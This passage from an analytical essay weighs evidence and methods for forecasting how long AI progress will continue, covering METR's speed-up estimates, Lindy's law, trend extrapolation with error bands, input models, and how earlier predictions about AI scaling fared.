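More recent evidence comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own benchmark index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. If METR is right, AI-assisted research is the kind of new source that Ge and colleagues said continued growth would need.

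METR listed several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the speed-up is visible only in models that the public can't use. With released models alone, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the pace before or after it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

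Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon calculated from checkable tasks leaves out this kind of work, where progress may follow a different curve.

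Records of everyday use support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that tests with automatic scoring select for tidy problems and leave out the complications of real work. The data cover one company and only a few months, so they are no better a basis for a long-range curve than METR's. Staff may also give AI harder work as models improve, which would slow the measured growth even if the models were improving quickly.

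## What to assume when the limit is unknown

None of these records shows when AI progress will level off, and neither does the rule that every exponential becomes an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that anyone who says AI will flatten out before it reaches some alarming level has two options. They can offer a model of what drives progress, such as data centres and better algorithms, and explain where existing models go wrong. Or they can treat progress as a black box, but then they need a default rule for how long an unexplained trend lasts.

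Alexander's default is Lindy's law, under which a trend with an unknown limit will probably last about as long again as it already has. In his example, if you know only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, it will probably erupt again within the hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it almost certainly won't. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, so he expects it to last another seven years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two.

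### Where the 22 percent comes from

Suppose you come across a trend at a random moment in its life, when it is t years old. It will end within s years only if more than t/(t + s) of its life has already passed. If every moment of its life is equally likely, the chance of that is

P(ends within s years) = s / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this is 2/9, or 22 percent. For the geyser that erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of another eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86 percent.

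The formula corresponds to a Pareto distribution in which the chance of lasting at least a given time is inversely proportional to that time. A trend that has lasted seven years then has a one in two chance of reaching 14 years, one in three of reaching 21, and one in ten of reaching 70. The median is therefore seven more years. The mean is infinite because very long lifetimes are not rare enough to keep it finite. If you count only the years up to some cutoff, doubling the cutoff adds roughly five years to the average.

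Alexander describes the law once as an average and elsewhere as a median, and the two versions give different forecasts. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, derives the version in which the mean remaining life is proportional to age. If that mean is seven years for a seven-year-old trend, the chance that the trend reaches a given total length is inversely proportional to the square of that length. The trend then has a 40 percent chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is just under three years.

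The starting date matters even more:

| Counting from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 16 years |
| 2017, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) | 9 years | 18% | 9 years |
| 2019, the start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% | 1.7 years |

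As Alexander words it, the rule applies to the time since a trend last changed shape, which favours a late start date. Time horizons have doubled much faster since 2024 than before, and Epoch AI's best forecasts used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. If that speed-up was a change of shape, the time should be counted from 2024. But the next change could be another speed-up, so 54 percent is not the chance of a plateau.

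Lindy's law also estimates how long a trend will last, while the argument is about what level of capability AI will reach. Seven more years of growth would multiply time horizons by about 8,000 at METR's slowest measured rate and by more than 400 million at its fastest, so two people who accept Lindy's law could still disagree about whether AI will become dangerous.

### Whether forecasters are that ignorant

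The physicist J. Richard Gott published the same rule in 1993 and applied it to subjects as different as Stonehenge and Broadway plays. Caves (2008) showed in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the usual argument for it fails. Half of all trends in progress are in the first half of their lives, but once you know a particular trend's age, your forecast depends on what you already believed about how long such trends last, with the lengths it has outlived ruled out. Under Gott's rule, for example, a 90-year-old would have an even chance of living to 180. Only the Pareto distribution above leads to the rule, and nobody has shown that technological trends follow that distribution.

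Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005, while treating them as an average team in a league of 30 gave 26 percent. They won in 2005, but one win doesn't show which estimate was better. Caves would use the rule only for something with no identifiable time scale, and even then its predictions are very weak. Its 95 percent range for the remaining lifetime runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for the scaling era is two months to 273 years.

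AI does have identifiable time scales. For example, the largest training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips for much longer. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects more generally that a trend needs a causal explanation before anyone extends it. Nobody extends a car's acceleration until it passes the speed of light, because people know how cars work. Alexander largely agrees. He would rather model the process, and offers Lindy's law only to people who reject the models. That is reasonable, but it makes the 22 percent a fallback for people who reject better evidence, and others shouldn't use it as a forecast.

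People also choose which trends to compare AI with. Astral Codex Ten defends extending trends by citing Moore's law, American economic output and solar panels, but these trends are famous partly because they lasted. By contrast, world population growth peaked in the 1960s, and Spain's economy took almost a decade to regain its 2008 size. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", since each side can answer one comparison with another. Sceptics who predict an early plateau have the same problem, because they also need a comparison that supports their date. People also ask how long a trend will last when it is in the news, rather than at a random moment. If that tends to be near the trend's peak, the rule overestimates how much longer it will last.

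A further objection is that AI progress may combine several trends. Suppose pretraining has been improving models since 2019 and reasoning since September 2024, and that each follows Lindy's law independently. The chance that progress falters within two years is then 65 percent if it needs both trends to continue, but 12 percent if either is enough. Forecasters can't use Lindy's law to determine which case applies.

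In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the same rule to the arrival of new methods. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives a median wait of another nine years for something equally important, with a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance of five or less. So even if language models stall, a successor could plausibly arrive soon.

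Alexander also predicts that if scaling stopped working, the leading companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and progress would then resume. Lindy's law doesn't support this, because it gives only a 5 percent chance of an advance as large as the transformer in any given six months. His better argument is that companies would search much harder than they do now, and that the field has far more researchers than it used to. Smaller advances may also be enough to restart progress, and they come more often. His list of landmarks includes training on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024.

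### A trend with error bands

Forecasters can instead extend a trend and estimate how wrong they are likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a forecast starts from the latest value and becomes less certain the further ahead it looks:

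expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from past data, m is the number of past yearly changes used, and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. The τ term accounts for the shocks that accumulate over those years, and the τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated trend, which matters more in longer forecasts. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for error in estimating K from only a few years of data.

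Suppose a technology has doubled its performance every year for seven years, with yearly shocks of about 35 percent in either direction (K = 0.3):

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | a factor of 1.5 |
| 2 | 4× | a factor of 1.8 |
| 5 | 32× | a factor of 2.9 |
| 10 | 1,024× | a factor of 6 |

To test the method, Farmer and Lafond went back to every possible year in each technology's record, used the previous six years of data to forecast the years that followed, and compared the forecasts with the real costs. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the model fit the errors once it allowed for that. In the example, this change would raise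 the ten-year error from a factor of 6 to a factor of 11. However, Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, which is partly why the fit is good.

They then forecast the 2030 price of solar panels from data up to 2013, when panels cost 82 cents per watt and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Their central forecast was about 15 cents per watt, with a 95 percent range from 2 cents to nearly $1.20. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

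This record is much better evidence than anyone has for Lindy's law, but it probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They used each technology's full history to decide, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They also tested whether the error bands were the right width, but not whether an S-curve would have been more accurate. In the tests by Sood and colleagues, which measured performance instead of cost, S-curves beat the exponential.

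The method also gives a sudden stop a very low probability if past growth was smooth. If the technology in the example stopped improving immediately, after five years it would be a factor of 32 below the forecast. The method gives about a 0.4 percent chance of a shortfall that large, or about 1 percent if good and bad years come in runs. Processor clock speeds, however, grew smoothly until heat stopped the increase.

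### A model of the inputs

Alexander cites the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as an example of a serious alternative. Such models project how much computing power and research effort developers will have, estimate how much these will improve AI, and account for AI speeding up further research. Unlike a trend line, they can include an expected slowdown, such as slower growth in chip supply.

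Information about inputs has improved forecasts of other technologies less than one might expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made. The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, probably because production often grows steadily, so a forecaster who knows the date learns little more from production. Inputs should matter more when their growth rate changes, as many forecasters expect to happen with AI compute.

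However, an input model needs a value for every quantity it includes. Over four years, the gap between the threefold and sixfold estimates of annual algorithmic progress alone grows to a factor of 16. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate such models against, and that nobody has independently validated the influential ones. Expert opinion isn't a stable substitute, since the median date in a large survey for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047.

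For the next year or two, extrapolating the trend with wide error bands seems the best default, because it needs few assumptions and has a track record in other technologies. Further ahead, an input model is more useful, despite its uncertain parameters, because growth in compute is expected to slow. Lindy's law is mainly useful as a check on confident claims that a trend is about to end.

### How earlier calls about AI turned out

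In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus was more cautious than his title, writing that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" and that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As a reader of his newsletter later pointed out, GPT-4 appeared about a year after the essay and was a significant advance on GPT-3. Much of that gain came from using about 70 times as much compute, so in this case the trend continued without a new source of growth.

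Marcus had made a similar prediction in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, where he wrote that the field "may well be approaching a wall". He later told *Communications of the ACM* that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). We can't yet tell whether that claim is right, and it is compatible with years of rapid progress. He also recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods such as ordinary computer programs. Today's models write and run programs as they work, so he may have been partly right about what would help, although he was wrong about the next few years of scaling.

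The reports of late 2024 made a narrower claim. Sutskever told Reuters that gains from larger pretraining had levelled off. The Obsolete Newsletter quoted a report in The Information about Orion, OpenAI's next large model. OpenAI employees said that Orion improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better at programming. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its disappointing reception fitted the reports. The reports were therefore largely right about that generation of pretraining, though later models may still have gained from more pretraining.

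They were a poor guide to AI progress as a whole. The newsletter's writer expected capabilities to keep improving, but more slowly than in the previous dozen years. But time horizons grew faster, because reasoning gave developers a new source of gains. The writer had pointed to o1 as a possible way forward, but doubted whether it would be affordable. On 19 December, *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Willison, 2024) summarised an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Stroebl, who expected longer reasoning to help with programming and mathematics but saw little reason for it to help with writing or translation. OpenAI announced o3 the next day, and the largest measured gains since then have indeed come in programming and mathematics.

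Optimists about pretraining did no better. In May 2024, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's previous flagship model. According to employees, it wasn't, and reasoning kept the trend going when larger pretraining was supposed to. Altman's broader prediction from 2021 has held up better. In an essay that Nautilus quotes, he expected computers to read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. Models now do both, though not always reliably, and developers needed more than larger pretraining runs to get there.

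Few of the people making these predictions had an incentive to be neutral. OpenAI was raising money on the promise of further progress, while Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals and stood to gain if investors believed that scale mattered less. These predictions are also among the most famous, not a representative sample, so counting how many each side got right would not show which side forecasts better.

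Most of the more recent predictions can't be judged yet. AI models soon passed the probable ceiling of the Wharton team's simpler curve, but it is too early to check Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027. Alexander's default, Lindy's law, has been tested for only about six months. Under that law, the scaling era had a 93 percent chance of lasting that long, so its survival is almost no evidence that the law applies to AI.
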